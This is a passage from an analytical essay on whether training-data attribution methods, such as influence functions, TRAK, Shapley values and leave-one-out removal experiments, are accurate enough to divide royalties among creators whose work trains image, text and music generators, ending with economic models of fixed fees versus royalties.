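Even perfect agreement about which of two documents matters more would not settle the payments. Suppose three methods score four catalogues and produce these invented shares:

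| Catalogue | Embedding method | Gradient method 1 | Gradient method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 73% | 18% |
| B | 26% | 18% | 73% |
| C | 24% | 7% | 7% |
| D | 22% | 2% | 2% |

The embedding method and the first gradient method rank all six pairs of catalogues in the same order, but A's share is 28% under the embedding method and 73% under the gradient method. The two gradient methods agree on five of the six pairs (83%), a higher rate than most of those Schoenegger and Roth found. Yet their disagreement on the remaining pair changes who receives more than half of the pool. If the pool were \$10 million, the first gradient method would pay A \$7.3 million and the second would pay it \$1.8 million.

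Pairwise accuracy counts every pair of creators equally, but a few creators usually receive most of the money. Two methods could agree on nearly all of the thousands of pairs among small creators and still disagree about the one pair that determines most of the payments.

### Which method works best

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on three uses: choosing good training data, finding unsafe training examples and finding the source of a fact. No method did best on all the tests, which makes it harder for a contract to settle disagreements between methods by naming the best performer.

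Simple methods did well at choosing training data. A one-billion-parameter model averaged 47.6% on seven standard tests when trained with data selected by gradient similarity, 47.5% with data selected by BM25, and 46.7% with random data. Gradient similarity required about 11 times as much computing as BM25. When Jiao and colleagues selected data for fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity did slightly worse than random selection on all three target tests.

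For unsafe data, the researchers hid fewer than 100 harmful examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. They then made the task harder by adding safe examples that looked similar, such as polite refusals of harmful requests. For facts, they replaced names consistently, for example Microsoft with Google, so that a method could not succeed just by matching words. These are the results for the eight-billion-parameter model:

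| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples with look-alikes | Sources of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gradient similarity, direction only | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Gradient similarity, direction and size | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| BM25 | not tested | not tested | 0.31 |

The scores for unsafe examples are average precision, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.01. The scores for facts are the proportion of all supporting examples that the method ranked in its top 50.

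Comparing internal states worked nearly perfectly until the test included look-alikes. The task was still possible, since the score of WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods had apparently relied heavily on style. In a royalty scheme, a similar weakness might credit an imitator for what the model had learned from the original artist.

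None of these tests closely resembles dividing money among catalogues. The methods also rank differently from task to task, so a good result in *DATE-LM* is a weak reason to name a method in a royalty contract.

### Tests with a known source

A better test of influence uses training data that the model has been shown to need. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammar pattern or a particular fact, and trained a second model without them. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. Then they checked whether influence functions traced the full model's correct answers to the removed sentences.

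Removing the sentences reduced accuracy much more for grammar than for facts. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, accuracy fell from 86% to 54% in the largest model. For facts that the training text mentioned at least ten times, it fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Removing some facts even improved accuracy on others. Without the sentences about Warsaw, the model no longer gave Warsaw instead of Prague as the Czech capital.

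The researchers tried three versions of the influence function and looked at the ten highest-scoring training sentences for each question:

| Property | Example | Top ten sentences with the property, best result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
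| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% |

BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly, probably because it could match words like "himself". It did as well as the best influence function on questions and worse on everything else.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the question, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". These sentences may have had a real influence, so the 30% figure does not necessarily mean that the other 70% were errors. The scoring for facts was also somewhat harsh, because a sentence counted only if it named both parts of the fact, even though the researchers had also removed some sentences that named just one.

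Some of the credit is still hard to defend. For the Wikipedia model, one method's top ten included both parts of the fact only 19% of the time, and 66% of the sentences named just one part. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these on a common adjustment that gives every training sentence's gradient the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. A payment scheme that used this adjustment would reward fragments like these.

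In the grammar tests, the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they influenced a correct sentence than an almost identical incorrect one. For reflexives and words that need a negative, measuring influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. A royalty scheme would lack such a comparison, because a generated song has no obvious incorrect version.

The researchers trained small models on at most 5.6 billion tokens (words or word pieces), using one random seed for each amount of data. They warn that influence functions may identify the wrong data and lead to unfair compensation.

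### Small models as cheap substitutes

Retraining would be a more reliable basis for payment if it required less computing. The best evidence that it could require less is in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025). Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained language models of different sizes on ten training sets and found that the sets that helped the small models mostly helped the large ones too. Models with 57 million parameters used 175 times less computing than models with 760 million, but the losses of the two sizes rose and fell together across the ten sets. This held even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing.

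In the earlier example, a training run cost \$2 million, so 16 runs cost \$32 million. If the same ratio of 175 applied, 16 small runs would cost about \$183,000, which a \$10 million pool could cover. Exact Shapley values would require 64 small models for six owners, at about \$730,000, and 1,024 for ten owners, at \$11.7 million, which is more than the pool.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used small image models to calculate TRAK scores for a large one. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using models up to 1,000 times smaller lowered the linear datamodeling score only from 0.21 to 0.19. But both scores are low, so attribution was poor even with the large model.

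The language results compare whole training sets, such as Wikipedia against another source. Individual catalogues would usually make much smaller differences, which noise can hide more easily. The correlation was also weaker on two of the six test sets, both of which involve answering questions. A high correlation does not guarantee similar shares, because a small model can rank catalogues correctly and still get the relative sizes of their effects wrong.

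*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) scored examples of bad advice with one language model and used the scores to filter training data for another. The scores carried over to other models, but usually worked best for the model that produced them. Scores from model A could work well for model B even when scores from B worked poorly for A. How well scores carried over had no simple relationship with model size, so a larger model was not always a better substitute.

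*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that TRAK scores from a substitute model work well if its architecture is similar to the target's, but can be much less accurate if the architecture differs, even when the models are similar in size. An outside auditor would therefore need to know the architecture of the developer's model, which commercial developers often keep secret.

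A small model also has its own seed and training history. It might provide an estimate of a catalogue's average influence using little compute, but it cannot be used to determine what that catalogue contributed to the specific training run that produced the deployed model.

### What the accuracy scores measure

Researchers usually judge attribution methods by comparing their predictions with retraining or by checking whether they find known sources. The linear datamodeling score does the former. It is a rank correlation, and noise from the seed can lower it even if a method is perfect. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show how much. If researchers retrain $R$ times on each subset of the data and average the results, the ordinary correlation they should expect is

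$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation without seed noise, and $\lambda$ is the variance caused by the seed divided by the variance caused by changing the subset. Seed noise reduces the rank correlation in a similar way.

For a typical image in a standard photograph test, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so changing the seed affected the model's output more than training on a different random half of the data. Even a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. Poor scores on such a test may therefore be due more to the seeds than to the method.

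Seed noise explains less of the prediction error for language models. When Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, $\lambda$ was only 0.39, partly because every run started from the same pretrained model. The influence function EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, scored 0.464 with five retrainings per subset. Correcting for seed noise would raise the score only to about 0.48, so most of the gap between the predictions and the retrained models has another cause.

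One possible cause is that the datamodeling score adds up individual scores, while the effects of training data often do not add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four contributors, in which the model works only if it has data from at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D. By symmetry, each contributor's Shapley value is a quarter. The predicted value of every pair is therefore one half, but only four of the six pairs produce a working model. Because the predictions are all the same, the rank correlation is undefined, and a division of the money that is exactly right under the Shapley rule cannot be scored.

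As Heidari and colleagues point out, a rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, so even a perfect score would not establish calibration.

Checking whether a method finds known sources does not test its calibration either. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) argues for this kind of test over removal tests for common visual concepts, because removing half of the training pictures may still leave many examples of the concept. But the result depends only on which items rank highest. Suppose ten real sources score 50 each and 1,000 irrelevant works score 1 each. The top ten would be exactly right, but proportional payment would give the irrelevant works two thirds of the money.

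Researchers who want their methods to do well on these tests have good reason to discard information about size. In *DATE-LM*, comparing only the directions of gradients generally worked better than also using their size. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* found the same for image generators. Its main test removes the top 2% of training images for each generated picture, retrains the model and checks whether the pictures change more than they do after random removals. A score of 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. On small photographs, the method scored 0.835 without gradient size and 0.783 with it.

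The researchers also left out a factor that depends on the model's error on each training image, because including it changed the result by less than 1%. Leaving it out could affect payments much more. In their derivation, an image with twice the error of an otherwise similar image would have four times the influence. Its creator would therefore receive 80% of the money paid for the two images, rather than the 50% they would receive without the factor.

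The researchers, most of whom work at Sony, say in their ethics statement that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation, and that people should consider the scores alongside independent evidence and the context.

Researchers can test calibration directly when there are few contributors. Heidari and colleagues trained a small classifier on every combination of ten groups of data, 1,024 in all, and calculated the exact Shapley values. They then estimated the values from about 700 of the combinations. The typical error was 0.068 for a method that adds up each group's effect and 0.010 for one that allows for interactions between groups. If a classifier with no data counts as zero, the ten groups' values add up to at most 0.69, or about 0.07 each, so the simpler method's typical error was about as large as an average group's value.

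## Removal experiments on single artists in large training sets

Researchers can train a model on every combination of ten groups of data, but an image generator may learn from thousands of artists, which is too many to test this way. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested how much a generated picture changes when they remove one artist from the model. They found that the effect of any single image, person or artist shrinks as the training set grows, which they call attribution decay. Their method comes from their earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024).

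### Removing an artist without retraining

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Dai and Gifford built theirs as an ensemble of separately trained networks and averaged the networks' predictions at each step. They trained about half of the networks on each artist's works, using a different combination of networks for every artist. To remove an artist, they switched off every network trained on that artist's works.

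An ensemble of four networks, with two assigned to each artist, can give each of six artists a different pair. Removing the artist assigned to networks 1 and 2 leaves networks 3 and 4, and each of the other five artists is in at least one of those. With 24 networks and 12 per artist, there are about 2.7 million combinations. One experiment used 24 networks for 1,336 public-domain pictures by 744 artists. Retraining without each artist in turn would have required 744 extra models.

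The researchers then removed one artist at a time and generated each picture again from the same starting noise. They measured change both pixel by pixel and by comparing embeddings, which capture more of a picture's content. A picture's counterfactual radius is the largest change any of these removals caused. A small radius means that no single artist was necessary for the picture.

The remaining networks never trained on the missing artist's works, so the result does not depend on an approximation like the influence function. But switching off half the networks also discards what they learned from everyone else. Some of the measured change therefore comes from the smaller ensemble, which probably makes single artists look more influential than they are.

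The design also can't remove many artists together. Each removal switches off about half of the remaining networks, so 24 networks fall to about 12, then 6, then 3. The design therefore can't be used to compute Shapley values, which require models trained on small groups of artists as well as large ones.

### How influence shrinks as the training set grows

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius fell as a power of the number of images. On logarithmic scales, training set size explained 85% of the variation in the pixel measure and 59% in the embedding measure.

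The result could arise simply because one image is a smaller fraction of a larger training set. To test this, the researchers divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so each removal took out the same proportion of the data at every dataset size. The radius still fell as the training set grew. It also fell when they trained 1,282 ordinary models on 256 or 1,024 digits, leaving out one digit at a time, so the ensemble design cannot be the whole explanation.

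The evidence about artists is thinner, because the researchers treated an artist's works as a unit in only two of the 24 ensembles. One was the model with 744 artists, and the other was trained on 50,000 artworks (by 2,108 artists, according to the 2024 paper). The radius was clearly smaller in the larger model, but the two models used different collections, so the number of images may not explain all of the difference. The researchers also did not remove anything like a picture agency's catalogue, which might supply a tenth of a training set.

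Their tests with text prompts used photographs of celebrities, so they don't establish what happens when a customer asks for a picture in a named artist's style. The artist's own captioned works are an obvious source for the model to learn what that name means. Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, judged about 20% of 372 prolific artists to be at risk of having their style copied. They measured resemblance, not influence, but removing these artists' works seems most likely to matter.

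In a test with pure black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever group of training images the researchers removed. Any other image is "unattributable" only in the sense that its radius is below a chosen threshold. Commercial models train on up to about a billion images, thousands of times more than the largest ensemble here used. If the trend continues, their outputs would typically have a very small radius. Near-copies of training images are exceptions, and Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which a commercial-scale model produced them about once in a million pictures. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* therefore goes too far in reporting that a causal link to a particular artwork is impossible to draw.

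### Similar pictures that had little influence

Dai and Gifford also used the ensembles to test attribution by similarity. They found the training image closest to each generated picture, removed its source and generated the picture again. In the model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one picture was *Man in Prayer*, by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing everything by Campin changed the picture substantially. In the model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another picture was Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, and removing everything by Jones left the picture largely unchanged.

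The researchers count an attribution as false if the new picture's closest match is still the image they removed. They also correct for matches that change by chance. Suppose the match stays the same in 60% of cases when they remove the matching source, and in 80% when they remove a random one. The false attribution rate is then 60/80, or 75%. The measured rate rose with the size of the training set.

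This is strong evidence against treating the closest match as the cause of a picture. But "false" here means that the match was unnecessary, which is a demanding standard. In the three-creator example, attributing an output to either A or B would count as false, even though the model learned that material from both.

### What leave-one-out would pay

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decay happens because large training sets repeat the same useful features. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) analyse an idealised version of this. The data falls into groups, and the model can learn everything useful in a group from one member, so further members add nothing.

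Suppose a model learns 20 styles, each adding 5 points of quality, and 50 artists work in each style. Removing any one of the 1,000 artists doesn't lower quality. Removing all 50 who share a style lowers it by 5 points, and removing everybody lowers it by all 100. Each artist's leave-one-out value is zero, so an artist's share of the total of these values would be zero divided by zero.

In practice, the seed would make the scores slightly different from zero. If the errors are symmetric and the scheme ignores negative scores, a \$10 million pool would pay about 500 artists an average of \$20,000 and the other 500 nothing. Changing the seed would change which artists get paid.

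Under exact leave-one-out, one more artist with a unique style would receive the whole pool, as C did in the three-creator example, even if that style were worth only a tenth of a point. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) includes a similar case, in which only the data point without a near neighbour has a non-zero leave-one-out value.

The Shapley value avoids this because it also counts the cases where few others have joined. An artist adds 5 points if they are the first of the 50 in their style to join, and nothing otherwise. The chance of being first is 1 in 50, so each artist's Shapley value is 0.1 points. The 1,000 values add up to 100, and each artist receives \$10,000.

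Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, try to reduce the computation needed to estimate Shapley values for image generators. They remove many of a trained model's parameters, then briefly fine-tune the smaller model on different groups of contributors instead of training a new model for each group. Because the original model was trained on everyone's work, the smaller one may retain some influence from the excluded contributors. The researchers prove that the resulting error in the Shapley values is bounded with enough fine-tuning, but the proof assumes, among other things, a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

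Small leave-one-out effects can even be a design goal. Differential privacy, a standard privacy protection, limits how much a model can depend on any one record. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) points out that leave-one-out value measures this same dependence. A developer that protected each artist's works this way would also limit what the artist could earn from payments based on leave-one-out value.

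### Shapley shares among very many contributors

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, work out what happens to one owner's Shapley value as more owners join. They assume that the other datasets are independent draws from one population of sources, and that the model's utility depends smoothly on the mix of data. With $I$ owners, the value of owner $i$ is then approximately

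$$\phi_i \approx \frac{n_i}{\bar n}\, c_i \,\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{I-1}}{I}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the size of the owner's dataset and $\bar n$ is the average size. The signal $c_i$ measures how the utility changes when the mix shifts from the population average towards this dataset. It is positive if the dataset has more of something useful than average, and negative if it has less.

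The Shapley value averages an owner's effect over every position in which the owner could join the training set. An owner who joins after $k$ others supplies about $n_i/(k\bar n)$ of the data, so the effect on the mix shrinks as $1/k$. The sum of these effects over all $k$ grows like $\log I$, where $I$ is the number of owners, so the average falls roughly as $\log I / I$. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of joining last, which is the smallest. With 10,000 owners, it gives about a tenth of the Shapley value.

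All the values shrink, so the shares depend on the values' relative sizes. The average value is always the total utility divided by $I$. The signals, weighted by dataset size, average to zero because they measure differences from the population average. If every dataset is equally useful, all the signals are zero and everyone gets an equal share. Otherwise, the differences between owners' values shrink more slowly than the average value, so the shares become more unequal as the number of owners grows.

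In an invented example, all catalogues are the same size and the total utility is 1. Half of them have a signal of 0.1 and the other half have −0.1, and the smaller terms that the formula omits are the same for everyone. If negative values count as zero, a \$10 million pool pays:

| Number of catalogues | Each catalogue with a signal of 0.1 | Each catalogue with a signal of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | \$152,000 | \$48,000 |
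| 10,000 | \$1,979 | \$21 |
| 1,000,000 | \$20 | \$0 |

In the limit, the owners with positive signals divide the whole pool in proportion to size times signal. The Shapley value therefore guarantees that the shares add up to the whole pool, but some contributors may get nothing. The limit might not describe a real generator, because the theory assumes that utility depends only on the mix of data, not the amount. A real model may also improve with more of the same kind of data, which would help owners of ordinary work. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude utilities defined by complex training procedures.

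Their result also implies that an estimate is useful only if its error shrinks faster than $\log I / I$, because the true value itself tends to zero. For the usual method of sampling random orders, their worst-case bound requires many more than $I^2/\log^2 I$ samples per owner. With 10,000 owners, that expression is about 1.2 million, and each sample compares two models. Their simulation needed fewer samples than the bound suggests, but it used a simple formula for the utility and trained no models.

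### Small effects and seed noise

Noise from the random seed matters more as the true effects shrink. Suppose removing an artist lowers a model's score by 0.1 points. If each score has a random error of 1 point, as in the earlier example with ten contributors, the leave-one-out error is about 1.4 points, or 14 times the effect. Averaging over 200 pairs of models, with and without the artist, would reduce the error only to the size of the effect. If ten times as many artists made each effect ten times smaller, reaching that point would take 20,000 pairs.

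*LoRIF* (2026) shows how much training removal experiments can require. To measure the effects of removing 50 examples one at a time from a small language model's training set of only 1,024, the researchers trained 51 models with each of 50 seeds, or 2,550 in all. They reduced the noise by giving the 51 models for each seed the same starting parameters and data order.

An artist whose removal makes no visible difference may still have a small influence that would take an impractical number of training runs to measure. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed different single examples from a dataset about concrete, the results were noisy and nearly indistinguishable. Averages over a very large number of runs revealed small differences, which the researchers' estimates captured.

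### Whether such an output owes anybody anything

Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly" refutes access, the opportunity to copy a work, which is part of the usual proof of copyright infringement. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) explains how someone could argue that an output cannot infringe a copyrighted image if removing that image from the training set would not have changed the output. Applying this argument to every image in the training set would leave nobody with a claim. The digital-rights group EFF makes a related argument about the model itself, that the expression taken from each training image could be too small to count as infringement.

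The argument about outputs mistakenly treats access and necessity as the same thing. The removal experiment shows only that the model could have produced much the same picture without a particular painting. A developer that downloaded the painting and trained on it still had access to it.

Removing an artist's files may not remove the artist's influence. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for the picture trade, notes that a well-known work survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. Dai told Yavuz that a model trained without any of David Hockney's paintings might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and glimpses of it in other images. Hockney would still have considerable influence on that output.

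Showing that a model can do without any one artist also doesn't show that it can do without all of them. If a motion passes by 60 votes to 40, no single supporter's vote was necessary, but the 60 votes together decided the result. In the example with 20 styles, the model can do without any one artist but is worthless if all of them are removed. Dai and Gifford accept that it is correct to attribute every output to the training set as a whole, and they list as a limitation of their 2024 paper that they did not remove several sources together.

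If payment depended on individual influence, developers would owe less as they took more work. Dai told Yavuz it is ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Dai and Gifford also describe a technique that developers could use, which is to generate pictures until they find one with a small enough radius. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford says that companies need to use these advances if they want to claim that their outputs aren't derivative. If payments depended on the radius, the same technique would let a company choose outputs for which it owed nothing.

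Artists' joint contribution is a better basis for a collective payment, such as a levy or a negotiated pool, and is much easier to measure. Someone could train one model on everything and another on public-domain works alone. The difference between them would probably be large compared with the variation caused by the random seed. If it were small, the case for a large payment would be weaker. Even a large difference would not establish a legal debt, which depends on whether the law requires permission or payment for training, or show how to divide the money among the artists.

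## Economic models of royalties and fixed fees under noisy measurement

A platform that cannot measure influence precisely can still tie a small part of each creator's pay to its estimates and pay the rest as a fixed fee. Zhang and colleagues work out how large that part should be. They model a music platform that licenses whole catalogues, then test four attribution methods on two music generators to see what kind of contract their scores could support.

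### A fixed fee plus a royalty

In the model, the platform offers each creator a fixed fee $f$ and a royalty rate $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The payment for a billing period, such as a month, is

$$w = f + \rho\, v, \qquad v = \hat a\, \pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the platform's revenue and $\hat a$ is the catalogue's attribution score, so $v$ is the revenue that the attribution method credits to the catalogue. A pure fixed fee has $\rho = 0$. The Shapley Royalty Share and the royalties in *Computational Copyright* are at the other extreme, with no fee and all of the pay depending on scores.

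Creators prefer steady pay. Zhang and colleagues put the value of a contract to the creator at

$$U = f + \rho\,\mathbb{E}[v] - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\rho^2\,\text{Var}(v),$$

where $\alpha$ is the creator's risk aversion. The last term is the amount of average pay the creator would give up to get rid of the variation. The creator signs if $U$ is at least as high as the outside option, meaning what the creator could earn without licensing to the platform.

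In an earlier example, a creator expected \$200,000 from a \$10 million pool, with a standard deviation of \$100,000 because of the seed. If the creator received 25% of the expected \$200,000 as a royalty and the rest as a fixed fee, the standard deviation would fall to \$25,000. With 2.4% as a royalty, it would be \$2,400.

### Why a platform that only wants profit pays a fixed fee

Suppose a creator could earn \$100,000 a year without licensing their catalogue. A fixed fee of \$100,000 a year is then just enough for the creator to accept a licence. Under a royalty contract, the creator's annual pay might have a standard deviation of \$20,000, and the creator might accept that risk only for an extra \$4,000 a year on average. The platform would then pay an average of \$104,000 a year for the same catalogue.

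Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the fee is just high enough for the creator to sign, the platform's expected profit from the catalogue is

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi a^*] - \bar U - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\rho^2\,\text{Var}(v),$$

where $a^*$ is the catalogue's true contribution and $\bar U$ is the outside option. Profit is highest when $\rho = 0$. Better attribution doesn't change this, because true contributions also vary, and the platform has to compensate the creator for that variation too.

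The fee in this result depends on what the creator would accept, not on what the catalogue contributes. If the catalogue adds \$1 million to revenue, the platform keeps \$900,000 of it. In the model, the creator's outside option also shrinks as AI music displaces their own sales, so they would sign for less. Large rights holders can do better by bargaining. In an extension of the model, a label with half the bargaining power would get \$550,000 for the same catalogue, assuming the platform would earn nothing from it without a deal.

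Noisy scores may also make some creators quit after a bad year. Zhang and colleagues model creators who leave whenever their pay for a period falls below their outside option. In the \$104,000 example, average pay is only \$4,000 above the outside option, so if pay follows a bell curve, it would fall short in about 42% of years.

### Where the royalty rate comes from

To justify a royalty, Zhang and colleagues add a second aim, which is that pay should rise and fall with the creator's true contribution. They choose the rate that maximises

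$$\rho\,\text{Cov}(v, a^*\pi) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\rho^2\,\text{Var}(v).$$

The first term rewards pay that moves with the true contribution, and the second is the cost of risk. Setting the derivative with respect to $\rho$ to zero gives $\rho = \text{Cov}(v, a^*\pi)/(\alpha \text{Var}(v))$. The model assumes that revenue is independent of the scores and measures scores as departures from their average. Revenue then cancels out, leaving

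$$\rho^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat a, a^*)}{\text{Var}(\hat a)} = \frac{\mathcal{I}}{\alpha},$$

which is informativeness divided by risk aversion, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100%.

If the score is the true contribution plus independent noise, informativeness depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the noise:

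$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}}.$$

A ratio of 0.05 gives an informativeness of about 0.048, so if a score rises by 100 points, the best guess is that the true contribution rose by about 5. With a risk aversion of 2, which Zhang and colleagues mostly use, the royalty rate is about 2.4%. At the same risk aversion, a ratio of 1 gives an informativeness of 0.5 and a royalty rate of 25%, and perfect measurement gives a rate of 50%.

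Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is a benchmark, not the rate a profit-maximising platform would choose. It applies only if the platform, an auditor or a regulator wants pay to follow contribution for its own sake.

The royalty rate also depends on an implicit choice about how much weight to give matching pay to contribution. If the parties cared twice as much about this aim, every rate below the maximum would double. The rate also depends on the unit of money. Risk aversion in the creator's utility is measured per unit of money, so a value of 2 with payments in thousands of dollars becomes 0.002 with payments in dollars. The same creator would then get a royalty rate 1,000 times as high, up to the maximum. The 2.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to the rate a real contract should set. Comparisons between creators are more reliable. If two creators have the same risk aversion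 and the aim has the same weight for both, an informativeness of 0.5 justifies about ten times the rate that 0.048 does.

### Tests on two music generators

For the first test, Zhang and colleagues took 475 tracks by 22 artists and fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an openly available audio generator. They trained one model on all the artists and 22 more that each left out one artist, then generated 200 pieces with the full model. They defined an artist's true contribution to a piece as the increase in the loss on that piece when the artist was left out. They compared these figures with scores from EK-FAC and from D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models:

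| Result | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with true contributions | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average ordinary correlation | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Typical score per unit of true contribution | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores had the wrong sign | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists with a signal-to-noise ratio above 0.1 | 11 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

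A rank correlation of 0.05 means that ordering the artists by score is barely better than ordering them at random. The ordinary correlations are higher, probably because they give more weight to a few large effects.

The two methods ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of more than 1,000. If that factor were the same for every artist, it would cancel out of the shares in a fixed pool. It would not cancel out in Zhang and colleagues' contract, which multiplies the score by revenue. Some artists' scores tended to fall when their true contributions rose, which would be a problem under either scheme. Some of these negative correlations may be due to chance, since most artists' correlations were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

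At a risk aversion of 2, neither method was precise enough for a mainly royalty-based contract with any of the artists. At a risk aversion of 1 or less, D-TRAK was precise enough for such a contract with one artist, who had 31 classical tracks, but the same artist's EK-FAC scores had the wrong sign.

These results are also a best case, because Zhang and colleagues rescaled each artist's scores to fit the retraining results before calculating the signal-to-noise ratio. The rescaling also reversed the sign where it was wrong. A platform could learn the right scale and sign for an artist only by retraining the model without that artist's work, which attribution methods are supposed to make unnecessary. It could reuse the correction for later songs, but probably only until it replaced the model.

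For the second test, they took a model that writes notes instead of sound and fine-tuned it on melodies and harmonies by 100 commercial artists. They generated 500 pieces per model and tested LoGra and TRAK. LoGra did clearly better, but no artist qualified for royalties under either method. Signal-to-noise ratios were about a tenth of what royalties would require, and the two methods' scales differed by a factor of about ten trillion.

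Zhang and colleagues estimate that current audio methods capture about 10% of the welfare gain that perfect attribution would bring. Capturing half would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times as high, which they describe as raising the median artist's ratio from about 0.05 to about 1. This target is rough, since that change is only a 20-fold increase. If the variance of credited revenue stays fixed, their formula makes the loss from noise proportional to $(1-\mathcal{I})^2$, and a ratio of about 0.41, an eightfold increase, would be enough. Better attribution also counts as a welfare gain only for someone who wants pay to follow contribution.

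Results for a commercial model could be worse. Each artist supplied about a twentieth of the fine-tuning music on average, far more than an independent musician would supply to a commercial generator. True contributions varied more for artists with larger catalogues, which should make their contributions easier to measure. Platforms that followed the formula would tend to pay royalties to large labels and fixed fees to independent musicians.

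Monthly scores may be more reliable than the test results for single pieces. The tests measure how contributions vary from one piece to the next, but the contract pays for a whole month. If contributions and errors both vary independently between pieces, adding up a month's scores leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. But if an artist's style becomes popular for a whole month, the true contributions add up faster than the errors, and the monthly score is more informative than the score for any one piece.

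### Seed noise in the true contributions

Zhang and colleagues describe one fine-tuning run for each artist they removed and report no repeat runs with a different random seed. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the 200 generated pieces, so they don't include variation between training runs. The quantity they call the true contribution therefore combines the artist's influence with any random differences between two runs.

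As a check, they report that the loss rose in 97.6% of the 4,400 combinations of artist and piece. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the full model generated the pieces and so has an advantage in predicting them. Almost any other model would probably have a higher loss on them, including one trained on the same 22 artists with a different seed. Training that model would have shown how much of the increase came from removing the artists.

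Random error in measuring the true contributions makes attribution methods look worse than they are. After the rescaling, informativeness equals the square of the correlation between scores and measured contributions, so seed noise lowers it in proportion to the noise's share of the variation in those measurements. If seed noise were as large here, relative to the effect of the data, as in Vary and colleagues' tests, removing it would raise informativeness from 0.048 to 0.067 (using their GPT-2 result) or to 0.21 (using their photograph result). It would reach 0.5 only if seed noise made up more than 90% of the variation. That is possible, because removing one artist changes a model much less than swapping large random subsets of the data, as Vary and colleagues did. However, all 23 models started from the same pretrained model, which should have reduced the noise.

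### When creators can still improve their work

The proof that a profit-maximising platform pays a fixed fee assumes that the catalogue is already finished. In another extension of the model, creators decide how much effort to put in after they know the contract, and effort multiplies their contribution. A fixed fee gives them no financial reason to make an effort. Even a platform that cared only about profit would then offer a royalty, at a rate of

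$$\rho^{**} = \frac{-1+\sqrt{1+4\beta}}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the cost of risk relative to the cost of effort. At the value of about 0.02 that Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration, the best rate is 98%. It falls to 62% if $\beta$ is 1 and to about 10% if $\beta$ is 100. If risk is costly enough, raising the rate too far even reduces effort, because a creator who contributes more also has more variable pay.

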